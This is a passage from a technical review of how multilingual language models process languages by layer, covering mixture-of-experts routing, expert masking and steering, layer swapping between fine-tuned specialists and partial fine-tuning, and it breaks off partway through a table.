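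Bandarkar and colleagues also compared routing across subjects within English. Routing for mathematical and medical texts differed from routing for general text most in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern across languages. The effect was weaker than for languages, but it is what the staged account predicts if the middle layers perform the task.

A simpler measure makes the early layers look less distinct. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, listed the experts that each language used most in each layer of Qwen3. They then measured each list's overlap with the English one (experts on both ÷ experts on either). These are the averages for MGSM problems:

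| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

For Swahili, the middle layers clearly share more with English than the early or late layers do. For Japanese, Russian and Spanish, the early layers share about as much with English as the middle ones, and only the late layers share less. In Phi-3.5-MoE, on a different set of questions, the average overlap was 0.23 in the early layers and 0.22 in the middle. Routing is therefore better evidence for a separate output stage than for a separate input stage, at least in languages the model handles well.

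Most of these measurements come from text that the researchers supplied, but routing can change once a model starts generating its own. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the language in which the model should solve a problem. The model used nearly the same experts to process both prompts in a pair, but for some pairs its routing diverged sharply as it generated the answers.

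### Language experts and task experts

To find specialised experts, Bandarkar and colleagues compared how often the router chose each one:

Δ(e) = share of tokens sent to expert e in special text − share in general English text.

They called an expert multilingual if Δ exceeded a threshold for any language other than English, and a task expert if Δ exceeded the threshold for English texts on mathematics or medicine. With the threshold at 0.3, a gap of 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the four models met both definitions.

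The absence of overlap is striking, but it depends on the threshold. An expert with a Δ of 0.25 for both Swahili and mathematics would count as neither a multilingual expert nor a mathematics expert. Few experts qualify at 0.3, so few could overlap. In layers 4 to 19 of GPT-OSS, only nine of 512 experts qualified for mathematics. If one in twenty experts in those layers were multilingual, there would be no overlap by chance about 63 per cent of the time. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the lack of any overlap in four models, but the finding applies only to the most specialised experts. The large majority have a Δ close to zero.

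Multilingual experts also appeared at every depth, though they were rarer and less specialised in the middle layers. A strict division into stages would leave none there, so the specialisation is a matter of degree.

*RA-MoE* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of language and task on routing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In each middle layer, which has 64 experts, it identified the eight whose use increased most on mathematics problems relative to general text, separately for English, Chinese and Spanish. The average overlap between languages was 0.458, equivalent to about five shared experts out of eight. The overlap between mathematics and a test of general knowledge, both in English, was 0.054, or less than one shared expert. The overlap across languages was about 8.4 times the overlap across tasks.

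The ratio is so large partly because the two tasks shared fewer experts than two random lists would, which would have an overlap of 0.071. The languages overlapped about 6.5 times as much as expected by chance. All three languages have plenty of training data, and Swahili or Bengali might share fewer experts. The comparison covers only the middle layers, so it can't show that they differ from the other layers in this respect.

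A label like "mathematics expert" doesn't describe everything an expert does. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that each expert typically handles a collection of narrow, unrelated topics rather than one coherent field. Switching off an expert because the router often selects it for Swahili text may therefore disrupt the model's processing of other text too.

### Switching off a language's experts

In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) disabled language-exclusive experts in Qwen3. They counted an expert as exclusive to a language if it was among the 15 experts that the language used most in that layer and if the language accounted for more than 40 per cent of the expert's total frequency across ten languages. They disabled these experts by lowering their scores so far that the router never picked them. This is gentler than deactivating neurons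 in a dense model, because the router sends the token to the next-best expert instead.

They masked experts in five layers at a time, at the start, middle or end of the network. The table shows the results of masking a language's own experts. XQuAD tests reading comprehension, and the last two rows give language fidelity, which they call language consistency.

| Measure | No masking | First five layers | Middle five layers | Last five layers |
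|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM accuracy, Bengali and Swahili | 69.8 | 30.2 | 66.0 | 46.4 |
| MGSM accuracy, six other languages | 89.4 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| XQuAD, five languages | 61.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 60.9 |
| Fidelity on MGSM | 90.9 | 92.0 | 90.6 | 56.9 |
| Fidelity in translation | 97.2 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 60.9 |

The late layers gave the clearest result. Without its late French experts, the model answered French problems in French only 3.6 per cent of the time, down from 88.0, but its accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4 to 88.0 per cent. The pattern was the same for German. This is much stronger evidence for an output stage than the drop of about a point that Zhao and colleagues found in dense models.

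Masking the late experts for Swahili had a different effect, reducing fidelity only from 90.8 to 85.6 per cent but accuracy from 54.8 to 20.4 (an appendix table gives 30.4). The model usually still wrote in Swahili but got more of the maths problems wrong. Every token of its written working passes through the last layers, so damage to its Swahili could easily spoil the reasoning as well.

In the early layers, nearly all the loss in MGSM accuracy was in Bengali and Swahili, whose scores fell by 31.2 and 48.0 points. The other six languages lost 2 points on average. The loss on XQuAD averaged only 3.1 points, almost all of it from Greek and English, though Chen and colleagues describe it as substantial. XQuAD includes neither Bengali nor Swahili, so it cannot show whether their MGSM scores fell because the model no longer understood the text.

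The "exclusive" experts also affected other languages. Masking the early Bengali experts lowered the Swahili score by 20.4 points, and masking the Swahili ones lowered the Bengali score by 12.0. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed 128 experts they had selected for Bengali, including some in the middle layers that many languages use. The Bengali score on a question-answering test fell from 54.2 to 1.0 and the Telugu score from 60.4 to 7.8, while English hardly changed. Languages with less training data evidently share some experts that matter little for English.

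Masking experts in the middle layers did little damage, but those layers had few exclusive experts to mask, so the method partly guarantees this result. A better test would remove equal numbers of experts at every depth. Exploratory trials by Bandarkar and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing two kinds of expert. They could suppress many multilingual experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, without much harm. Performance dropped sharply when they instead suppressed multilingual experts in the early and late layers, or task experts in the middle. If the layers differed only in how well they tolerate damage, suppressing either kind should have been safe in the same layers.

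### Steering and training the router

If a model fails in Swahili because it doesn't reach the right experts, pushing it towards them should help. Bandarkar and colleagues took the middle-layer experts that mathematics or medicine favoured in English and raised their scores when the model worked in other languages:

g′(e) = g(e) + λs,

where s is the standard deviation of all the scores in that layer and λ was usually 0.5. In some runs they forced the router to choose the expert instead. Each intervention involved between 2 and 23 experts.

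| Model | MGSM, ten languages | Medicine, 13 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 → 78.0 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 → 58.9 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9 → 71.5 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

These averages exclude English, whose MGSM scores fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points. The benefit therefore doesn't come simply from using mathematics experts more. Results for individual languages ranged from a gain of 9.6 points for Swahili in GPT-OSS to a loss of 4.4 points for Thai in Qwen3. The researchers tuned the threshold and strength for each model, which may overstate the gains. But the choice of layers mattered more than either setting, and moving slightly outside the middle region made the models worse.

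Chen and colleagues tried a similar method on another mathematics benchmark. Steering Qwen3 towards experts that English uses raised the average score over six languages by 1.9 points, and nearly two-thirds of that gain came from Swahili. Steering towards experts that Chinese uses raised the average by 0.7 points. They attribute the difference to how closely the languages are related, since Japanese gained only from steering towards Chinese. But the same was true of German, which is more closely related to English. They reported results for the steering strength that worked best, so these gains may be overstated too.

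Training can build the same idea into a model. Deng and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved in English but not in the target language. While fine-tuning on the target language, they penalised any difference between its routing on those problems and the stored English routing:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(English routing ‖ target routing).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. The penalty covered only the task experts in the middle layers and the total weight on all other experts. Across three models, three tasks and six languages, fine-tuning with this penalty beat ordinary fine-tuning in 53 of 54 cases and tied in the other, with an average advantage of 2.4 points.

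Copying the routing of languages other than English also helped. When the target was Japanese, DeepSeek-V2-Lite gained 3.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning by copying English routing, 1.7 by copying Chinese and 1.2 by copying Spanish. English worked best, but the model also solved the most problems in English, so the experiment can't show whether the larger gain came from a special role for English or from copying a language the model handles better.

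Zheng and colleagues trained only selected experts, not the router. They chose language-specific experts in the early and late layers and shared experts in the middle layers. This raised Qwen3's Bengali score from 51.5 to 54.2 with little effect on most other languages. Leaving the middle experts out of training did the least harm. But in Phi-3.5-MoE, training the experts that Bengali used most worked better, scoring 49.5 against 46.9 for the layer-based selection.

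### Whether dense models work the same way

The convergence in the middle layers probably extends to dense models, since routing depends on hidden states and those converge in dense models too. Most studies of dense models also find language-specific neurons concentrated near the first and last layers.

The clean split between language experts and task experts is less likely to carry over to dense models. Developers often train routers with a penalty for uneven use of experts. Wang and colleagues show that this penalty pushes the router to sort tokens by their differences rather than by what they have in common. A dense model has no router and therefore no such pressure, so the same neuron might be used for both Swahili and arithmetic.

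Routing also applies only to the feed-forward blocks, and every token passes through the whole of each attention block. These experiments can't test MWork's claim that middle attention blocks reason in English, but they are relevant to its claim that the middle feed-forward blocks supply knowledge held in many languages. Unlike Mistral's language-specific feed-forward neurons, Qwen3's language-exclusive experts are scarcest in the middle layers, which suggests that languages share much of whatever knowledge those layers hold.

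## Layer swapping between two fine-tuned models

Layer swapping combines skills in dense models, much as choosing experts does in mixture-of-experts models. It takes some layers from a model fine-tuned on Swahili and the rest from a copy of the same model fine-tuned on mathematics. The method is useful because mathematics training data is plentiful in English but scarce in Swahili. It also tests the staged account, which predicts which layers should come from each model.

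In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 to 40,000 examples each. The mathematics specialists were trained only on English word problems. The language specialists were trained on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, including translation and question answering but no mathematics. Layer swapping combines models from two separate training runs, whereas Körner and colleagues built their hybrids from different checkpoints of a single run.

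### From weight changes to an algorithm

Bandarkar and colleagues first looked at where fine-tuning had changed the weights. For each weight matrix they computed

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

and counted the rows whose average change exceeded a threshold. In the language specialists, attention weights changed most, notably in the first and last couple of layers, while feed-forward weights hardly changed until the last few layers. In the mathematics specialists, the first half of the network stayed largely the same and both kinds of block changed in the second half.

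The researchers then tried to undo part of the mathematics training so that it would interfere less with the language training. When they undid the smallest changes, they had to keep the updates to at least 70 to 80 per cent of the weights to preserve the mathematics specialists' improvement. Undoing changes by layer position worked much better. The specialists were still as good at mathematics after the researchers restored the first five layers and the last two to their original values.

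The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance, since the last two layers of the mathematics specialists were among those that changed most. The language specialists also don't fit the summary as neatly as it suggests. In one Swahili specialist, 78 per cent of the rows in one attention matrix of layer 24 changed by more than the threshold, compared with less than 1 per cent in layer 4. Layer swapping keeps layer 4 of this specialist and discards layer 24.

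A proper control would undo the mathematics training in the middle layers instead, as Bandarkar and Peng (2025) did with four models in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*. Training on English mathematics raised the models' average English MGSM score from 78.4 to 80.1 per cent. Undoing it in the bottom eight and top four layers lowered the score to 79.8, while undoing it in the layers between lowered it to 78.9. The differences are small but in the direction that the staged account predicts.

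The algorithm itself is short. Number the L layers from 0, and let b and u be the numbers of bottom and top layers to take from the language specialist. The weights of layer j in the new model are

θ(j) = θ_language(j) if j < b or j ≥ L − u

θ(j) = θ_maths(j) otherwise.

With the default values, b = 5 and u = 2, a 32-layer model gets layers 0–4 and 30–31 from the language specialist and layers 5–29 from the mathematics specialist. The embeddings and the output head are averages of the two specialists' weights. The combined model needs no further training. Bandarkar and colleagues also allow up to two transition layers at each boundary, which average the weights of both specialists, but these brought no significant benefit. They suggest this is because the specialists had trained too briefly for their hidden states to diverge.

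Other settings with b between 3 and 5 and u between 0 and 2 worked about as well. In the smallest swap that worked, no top layer came entirely from the language specialist. The method is therefore weak evidence for a separate output stage, especially since MGSM checks only the final number.

### Scores on school mathematics

For each language, Bandarkar and colleagues combined each of three language specialists with each of three mathematics specialists, which gave nine pairs. The table shows average MGSM scores. In an "averaged model", the weights at every layer are an average of the two specialists' weights.

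| Language | Base model | Language specialist | Mathematics specialist | Averaged model | Swap, default settings | Swap, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

The default swap beat both specialists in Swahili and Telugu. It scored slightly below the mathematics specialist in Bengali and 4.2 points below it in Japanese. The default swap and the mathematics specialist both average 32.7 over the four languages. According to the paper's abstract, the merged models outperform the specialists by 10 per cent across all four languages, but the average scores for each language show an advantage of that size only in Swahili and Telugu.

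The researchers point out that their Japanese specialists had barely improved on the base model, and that Llama was already fairly good at mathematics in Japanese. The undoing experiment supports the first explanation. If restoring the original outer layers does not lower performance in Japanese either, putting in the Japanese specialist's layers must have caused most of the 4.2-point loss. Swapping may help most in languages where understanding is the model's main weakness, though four languages are too few to be sure.

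For Swahili, the researchers also fine-tuned models on the mathematics and Swahili data together. These averaged 32.1, which differs from the default swap by less than one of MGSM's 250 problems. The best swapped model scored 37.2 and the best jointly trained model 32.8, but the swapped model was the best of nine pairs under the best settings, while the jointly trained model was the best of only three. Across all the languages tested, joint training scored higher than swapping, at 46.0 against 44.1. A more elaborate merging method, which removes conflicting weight changes before combining the rest, averaged only 29.5 in Swahili.

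Bandarkar and Peng repeated the comparison on four instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the more multilingual Aya Expanse 8B. These are their average MGSM scores in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Base | 19.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 19.6 |
| Language specialist | 20.3 |
| Joint training | 20.4 |
| Layer swap | 21.5 |

Swapping also worked better than freezing the unwanted layers before training. The gains were much smaller than in the first study, probably because these models already had substantial training in mathematics. A language specialist's scores on general tests of understanding predicted the quality of the merged model better than its MGSM score in the target language did. This makes sense if the language specialist mainly contributes understanding and the other model contributes the mathematics.

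To explain why layers from separate training runs fit together, Bandarkar and Peng treat each specialist as the base model plus an update:

swapped model = base + language update in the outer layers + mathematics update in the middle layers.

They cite evidence that such updates behave almost linearly within a layer, so one can add or remove them without disrupting the rest. But most of what the model knows about Swahili and arithmetic is in the base weights, which the two fine-tuned models share. Swapping layers therefore tests only where fine-tuning made its improvements, and the original abilities might be elsewhere.

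### Other skills and other cuts

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, replaced the mathematics specialist with one fine-tuned on 2,000 English safety examples. They kept the bottom eight and top four layers of the language specialist in Llama 3.1 8B, but the bottom four and top eight in Qwen3 8B. They then used a judge model to count unsafe replies to harmful requests in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. In Llama, the average share of unsafe replies was 53.9 per cent for the language specialists, 31.5 per cent after the swap and 24.2 per cent for the safety specialist alone. In Qwen3, the share fell from 44.6 to 7.1 per cent in Korean but rose from 73.4 to 74.8 per cent in Swahili. The Swahili figures are unreliable, since the judge model's labels matched those of human annotators on only 64 per cent of a sample of replies.

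Safety training tended to change the middle layers more and language training the outer ones, but the pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili. Shin and Hwang conclude that a fixed split between middle and outer layers may not suit every language. Their alternative compares the relative sizes of the two updates in each layer and takes the layer from the specialist with the larger update, or averages the two layers if the updates are close in size. In Llama this lowered the average only from 31.5 to 31.4 per cent. The improvement was larger with a second judge, from 21.2 to 18.7. The benefit may be modest because the size of an update is a poor measure of its importance.

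A newer approach adjusts the merging weights for each question. According to *Enhancing Multilingual Reasoning via Steerable Model Merging* (2026), a model merged this way averaged 60.0 per cent on MGSM, compared with 57.0 per cent for a fixed merge.

### Swapping in layers that learned to reason in English

The specialists in these studies differ in both language and skill, whereas Lasbordes and colleagues swapped layers between models that had learned the same skills in different languages. They had a model translate about 500,000 English examples of long written reasoning into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each of these languages, they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3 8B. One learned to reason in that language, and the other learned from the same questions and answers with the reasoning left in English. They also trained a specialist entirely on the English originals.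 Every model had about the same amount of training.

With training matched in this way, reasoning in English scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average across the five benchmarks. Much of the difference came from competition mathematics, where the gap ranged from about 5 points to a high of 12 in Swahili. An earlier study that used the same base model and far less training data found an average gap of about 19 points on those problems.

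The researchers then compared the training updates of the six specialists that reason in their own languages, including English. The average cosine similarity between pairs of updates was low at both ends of the network and about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22 (of layers 0 to 35). In those middle layers, a single direction accounted for 65 to 74 per cent of the variation in the updates. This second measure adds little, because six equally long updates with a similarity of 0.6 would already give (1 + 5 × 0.6) ÷ 6, or 67 per cent. The six models learned from translations of the same examples, so the alignment is consistent with a middle stage that handles content regardless of language.

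To find the best layers to swap, the researchers copied ten neighbouring layers at a time from the English specialist into the French one. They measured accuracy and language fidelity, here the share of reasoning texts in French. Fidelity stayed near 100 per cent when the copied layers were between 0 and 22, and collapsed when they extended further. Little of the English specialist's advantage in accuracy transferred unless the copied layers included the middle of the network.

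This result is close to the stronger test needed for the staged account, in which a swap works in one place and fails in others. It is good evidence that the middle and output stages are separate. The evidence for a separate input stage is weaker, because replacing the French specialist's early layers with English ones did not cause a comparable collapse. Qwen3 could probably read French well enough before either specialist was trained.

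The researchers therefore copied layers 13 to 22 in every language except Chinese. There, about 60 per cent of the reasoning texts switched to English partway through, and the researchers had to stop at layer 20 to keep them in Chinese. The boundary of the output stage thus varies between languages even within one model. The table gives the average score over all five benchmarks and the share of the gap that the swap closed:

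share closed = (swapped − own language) ÷ (English reasoning − own language).

| Language | Reasoning in own language | After the swap | Reasoning in English | Gap closed | Gap closed on competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 89% | 48% |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 83% | 50% |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 | All | 46% |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 27% | 25% |
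| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 60% | 22% |

The averages somewhat overstate how well the swap works. On school mathematics in French, it raised the score from 92.8 to 97.4 per cent, above the 94.5 per cent of the model that reasons in English. In the average, this surplus offsets the remaining shortfalls elsewhere. On competition mathematics, where reasoning in English helps most, the swap closed half of the gap at best. The researchers also chose the layers using French scores on the same benchmarks, so the results for German, Spanish and Swahili are a fairer test. A smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, showed a similar pattern in French, but most of its gain came from school mathematics.

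Layers from an English specialist might also bring in American or British assumptions. Native speakers wrote a test of everyday reasoning in each language, with many questions about local customs. The swapped models did better on it than the unswapped ones in German, Spanish and Swahili, and less than a point worse in French and Chinese.

### Why Chinese and German layers did not help

English layers raised the French specialist's average score from 72.4 to 74.7. When Lasbordes and colleagues instead copied layers 13 to 22 from the Chinese or the German specialist, the score was 72.3 or 72.1, about the same as without a swap. If the middle of the network is largely language-agnostic, as they describe it, layers from other languages might have been expected to help as much as English ones.

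Their explanation is that the base model's middle layers already lean towards English, so the English specialist could build its reasoning directly on them. That fits a staged account with an English-leaning middle stage better than one whose middle stage treats all languages alike.

A simpler explanation is that the English specialist reasons better because it had better training data. It learned from the original texts, while the others learned from machine translations that were somewhat less coherent because the researchers had translated the texts in separate chunks. The English specialist scored 77.0 per cent on the English benchmarks, while the others, reasoning in their own languages, scored between 72.4 and 74.5 on the same questions. Layers from a donor that is no better than the recipient have little to add, even if the middle stage is completely neutral. The researchers accept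 that translation errors mainly affect the models that reason in other languages, but they don't connect this to the failed swaps.

The failed swaps also did almost no harm. Putting ten layers that had learned to reason in Chinese into the middle of a French model lowered its score by only 0.02 points. If those layers had reasoned in a specifically Chinese way, the score should have fallen further. The experiment is therefore good evidence that specialists in different languages use compatible formats in their middle layers, but it provides little evidence about whether that format is English. Training another English specialist on text translated into French and back would help to show whether the English layers improved the French model because of their format or because of better training data. If the new layers improved it as much as the originals did, data quality would not be the reason.

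### How many late layers the output needs

The swaps give different estimates of how much of the network the output stage occupies. Bandarkar and colleagues needed at most the top two of 32 layers from the language specialist, while Lasbordes and colleagues had to keep the last 13 of 36. Differences in training probably explain much of this gap. The mathematics specialists had trained only briefly on English problems, and the base model could already write some Swahili. The English reasoning specialist had trained on billions of tokens of English, so its late layers tended much more strongly to continue in English.

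Merging larger models also required changing the mix gradually over many late layers. Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, merged a Thai model with a reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1, both from the 80-layer Llama 3 family. When they gave the reasoning model 75 per cent of the weight at every layer, 59.8 per cent of the replies met their standard for Thai, which allowed some English but no other language. Steadily reducing its weight from layer 53 onwards, to 12.5 per cent at the top, raised the figure to 87.6 per cent.

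The average score on six mathematics and programming tests fell from 64.9 to 62.2, mostly because the model solved three fewer of 30 competition problems in Thai. The late layers therefore had a large effect on the language and a small one on reasoning. Pipatanakul and colleagues did not try giving the Thai model more weight in the early layers instead, so part of the improvement could come from using more of the Thai model, regardless of layer.

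Translation makes the problem clearer because researchers can change the input language while keeping the output language the same, or the reverse. In *One Model to Translate Them All*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, each to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They then merged the copies at every layer and scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences they shared with a reference translation.

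Merging the four models that translate into English gave an average of 48.5, compared with 32.1 for the base model and 58.5 for the separate models. Merging the four that translate out of English gave only 23.7, compared with 22.9 for the base model and 51.6 for the separate models. Models with different input languages can therefore share weights much more easily than models with different output languages. The second merge scored low partly because the base model was poor at writing the four Indian languages. With German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian instead, merging did less damage but still removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

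To locate the damage, Gain and colleagues put some of the target language's original layers back into the merged model:

| Model translating out of English | Average score |
|---|---|
| Merged | 23.7 |
| Merged, last layer restored | 26.7 |
| Merged, last five layers restored | 36.4 |
| Merged, five random earlier layers restored | 25.0 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 39.3 |
| Separate models | 51.6 |

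Restoring the last five layers recovered 45 per cent of the loss, while restoring five random earlier layers recovered 4 per cent. This is good evidence that much of the conflict lies near the output. But more than half of the loss remained, and the score was still rising as the researchers restored more layers, so the last five of the 36 layers probably don't contain the whole output stage.

The researchers attribute the conflict to a mismatch in how the models arrange their hidden states. They compared the models on a scale where 1 means that the same sentences are close to each other in both models. In the final layer, models with different target languages scored above 0.95 while reading the English sentence, but only 0.10 to 0.25 while producing the translation. One layer earlier, the scores during translation were between 0.69 and 0.89. Restoring the final layer recovered only 3 of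 the 28 missing points, which suggests that the mismatch in that layer is not the main cause. The models also used largely the same feed-forward neurons, with similar frequencies, so the conflict does not come from each language having its own set.

Gain and colleagues propose a model with merged lower and middle layers and a separate set of final layers for each target language. The model would use the set for the language requested. They have tested this only by restoring layers, without training the parts to work together. Even with five layers restored, the merged model scored lower than the one trained on all four languages together, so the design would still need a better way to combine the lower and middle layers.

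## Fine-tuning only some layers or neurons

Gain and colleagues restored some of a model's original layers after training. Researchers can instead restrict the training, freezing most of the weights and updating only the part that seems responsible for a failure. If the stages are separate, this should repair the failure precisely and with little compute. Suppose a model solves the tennis-ball problem but answers a Swahili question in English. Training only its output stage should correct the language without changing the arithmetic, while training an equally large part elsewhere should help much less.

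Training only a few layers can work well whether or not a model has stages, so it is essential to compare the results with those from training other parts of the model. *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (2026) describes training a few layers as a common way to save computation, and mentions one method that chooses the layers based on properties of their weights.

### Training the last layers to keep to a language

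*LinguaMap* applies the idea to Qwen3 32B and BLOOM 7.1B. To find where the output language emerges, the researchers decoded each layer with the logit lens and identified the language of the resulting words. They also averaged the hidden states over each prompt and compared the averages for English prompts with those for their translations. They define the start of language-specific generation as the point where the intended language overtakes English among the decoded words and the similarity between translations starts to fall without recovering. In Qwen, this happened after layer 55 of 64.

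That leaves nine layers, but the researchers trained far fewer. They tried training the last one to five layers, with one to five passes through the training data, and kept the best combination. For BLOOM, they trained only the last layer. For Qwen, they trained the last two layers according to the main text and the last three according to an appendix. The reported total of 1.5 billion trained parameters, just under 5 per cent of the model, fits three layers better, since each layer has about half a billion. The researchers therefore used the layer analysis to focus on the end of the network, but chose the number of layers by trial and error.

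The training set had about 2,000 business questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with instructions in English and worked reasoning in the language of the question. The table gives Qwen's language fidelity and then its task score. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, used here without its business subjects.

| Test | Before training | All layers trained | Last layers trained | Random layers trained |
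|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, one language throughout | 65.6 / 66.6 | 99.5 / 90.5 | 99.2 / 86.8 | 65.9 / 0.1 |
| MGSM, English instructions | 6.8 / 57.0 | 95.0 / 87.0 | 98.6 / 84.6 | 53.8 / 0.0 |
| MMLU, English instructions | 8.4 / 60.5 | 99.9 / 78.8 | 99.6 / 74.4 | 98.3 / 1.7 |
| XQuAD, one language throughout | 81.1 / 55.5 | 100 / 57.6 | 99.8 / 55.9 | 47.4 / 0.4 |
| XQuAD, English instructions | 11.0 / 52.7 | 100 / 51.9 | 100 / 53.5 | 97.9 / 1.1 |

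Training only the last layers was enough to make the models answer in the right language, as the staged account predicts, but accuracy on MGSM and MMLU was 2 to 4 points lower than with full training. Qwen's XQuAD score in Hindi also fell from 29.5 to 17.1 when the whole prompt was in Hindi, a loss that isn't visible in the averages. Full training caused a similar drop, so the drop probably comes from making Qwen work in Hindi rather than from the choice of layers. BLOOM also answered in the right language almost every time, but it never solved more than a few per cent of the MGSM problems, so little can be concluded from it about accuracy.

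The gains in accuracy are harder to explain. Qwen's score on English MGSM problems rose from 66.0 to 95.6 per cent, although it had already answered all of them in English before fine-tuning and the training set contained no mathematics. The last layers must have learned something besides which language to use, perhaps the required answer format or how to finish within the 512-token limit.

As a side effect, the training reduced BLOOM's fidelity on English MMLU questions from 99.0 to 87.5 per cent in the setting that the researchers chose for that model.

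Training only the random layers destroyed the model's accuracy, but full training updated those same layers without such damage, so it is hard to see why training them alone should be catastrophic. Some runs that trained the last layers also collapsed. After four passes through the data, training only Qwen's last four layers gave an accuracy of 4.8 per cent, while training the last five gave 73.9 per cent. Jumps like this look like unstable training, so the random layers are not a decisive control. A stable run that trained a few middle layers would be a better one.

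The researchers also found that the middle layers represented translations as similarly to one another after training as before. This result was guaranteed because those layers were frozen, and changing later layers can't alter the earlier states for the same prompt. The researchers nevertheless take it as direct evidence that the model's reasoning was unharmed.

The remaining results are good evidence that a small change near the output can correct the language, much as Nie and colleagues found when they switched off late neurons. These results don't show that the failure began there, because the last layers can override almost anything earlier layers have done.

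### Freezing layers and resetting them

Bandarkar and Peng compared two ways to confine mathematics training to part of a model. They either froze the other layers before training, or trained the whole model and then reset those layers to their original weights. Resetting worked at least as well as freezing in every comparison, even though the layers that weren't reset had adapted to changes that the reset removed.

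Freezing and resetting layers gave similar results. On English MGSM, freezing the bottom eight and top four layers gave the same average score as resetting them. With the bottom six and top two layers, freezing gave 79.7 per cent and resetting gave 80.0. The gap was widest, at 0.7 points, when only the outer layers kept their mathematics training. In that case, freezing the middle layers left the models slightly worse at mathematics than before the training.

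Freezing also made layer swapping less effective. When each specialist had trained only the layers it would contribute, the combined models averaged 20.4 per cent in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. That was 1.1 points below swaps between fully trained specialists and no better than ordinary training on the mixed data. So the paper's statement that every modular method beat the ordinary baselines doesn't hold for layer swapping with freezing, at least without the less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that the researchers also tried.

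A third method averaged 21.0, half a point below swapping, although they had expected it to do best. It alternated between updating the outer layers on a batch in the target language and updating the middle layers on a batch of English mathematics, which should have let the two parts adapt to each other.

They attribute the weakness of freezing to the optimiser having fewer directions in which to move. When every weight is trained, many of the changes turn out to be unnecessary, but they help the useful layers reach a better solution. Research on pruning has similarly found that networks trained whole and then cut down do better than networks cut down before training. A simpler reason may also be that the partly frozen models learned a little more slowly and every run made only one pass through the data.

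Bandarkar and Peng explain successful swaps by the near-linearity of fine-tuning updates. For small updates, this means that

f(θ + Δ_outer + Δ_middle) ≈ f(θ) + G_outer · Δ_outer + G_middle · Δ_middle,

where θ is the base model's weights, f is one of its outputs, and each G measures how strongly that output responds to a small change in those layers. No term multiplies the two updates together, so the effect of one does not depend on the other. The resetting results roughly fit this. Keeping only the middle update raised the English score by 1.4 points, and keeping only the outer update raised it by 0.5. Together that makes 1.9, close to the 1.7 points that the whole update achieved.

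This explanation weakens the case for separate stages. Even if every layer handled both Swahili and arithmetic, half of the Swahili update and half of the mathematics update would each still bring some benefit and work together, as long as the updates were small. A successful swap would then show that fine-tuning had changed the models only slightly.

The evidence for the staged account here is that the middle layers held more of the mathematics gain than the outer ones. This evidence is modest, because the middle region is larger (20 of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B) and would hold more of the gain even if every layer contributed equally. Bandarkar and Peng give scores for the reverse choice of layers only in English. A much more informative test would combine the middle layers of the Swahili specialist with the outer layers of the mathematics specialist and measure the result in Swahili.

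Some evidence also suggests that the parts are not fully independent. In a trial with Qwen 2.5 7B, alternating between the datasets after every step raised the Swahili score by 3.2 points, while switching only after 1,171 steps lowered it by 1.2. If the two updates simply added up, the timing should hardly matter. However, the trial covered only one model and one language, and 3.2 points is only eight problems.

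### Training one language's neurons

A finer test is to train only the neurons used to process a particular language. Zhao and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B to predict the next word in a few hundred Wikipedia articles in one language, updating only the neurons selected by their detection method, PLND. These neurons made up about 0.1 per cent of the parameters.

With 400 articles, average scores in German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian rose by 4.4 points on reading comprehension (XQuAD), 4.3 on commonsense questions (X-CSQA), 3.4 on mathematics (MGSM) and 2.3 on summaries (XLSum). With 800 articles the scores were worse than with 400, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia. They also trained four languages in which the model was weaker. The table gives the average over the same four benchmarks:

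| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Thai | Arabic | Swahili | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
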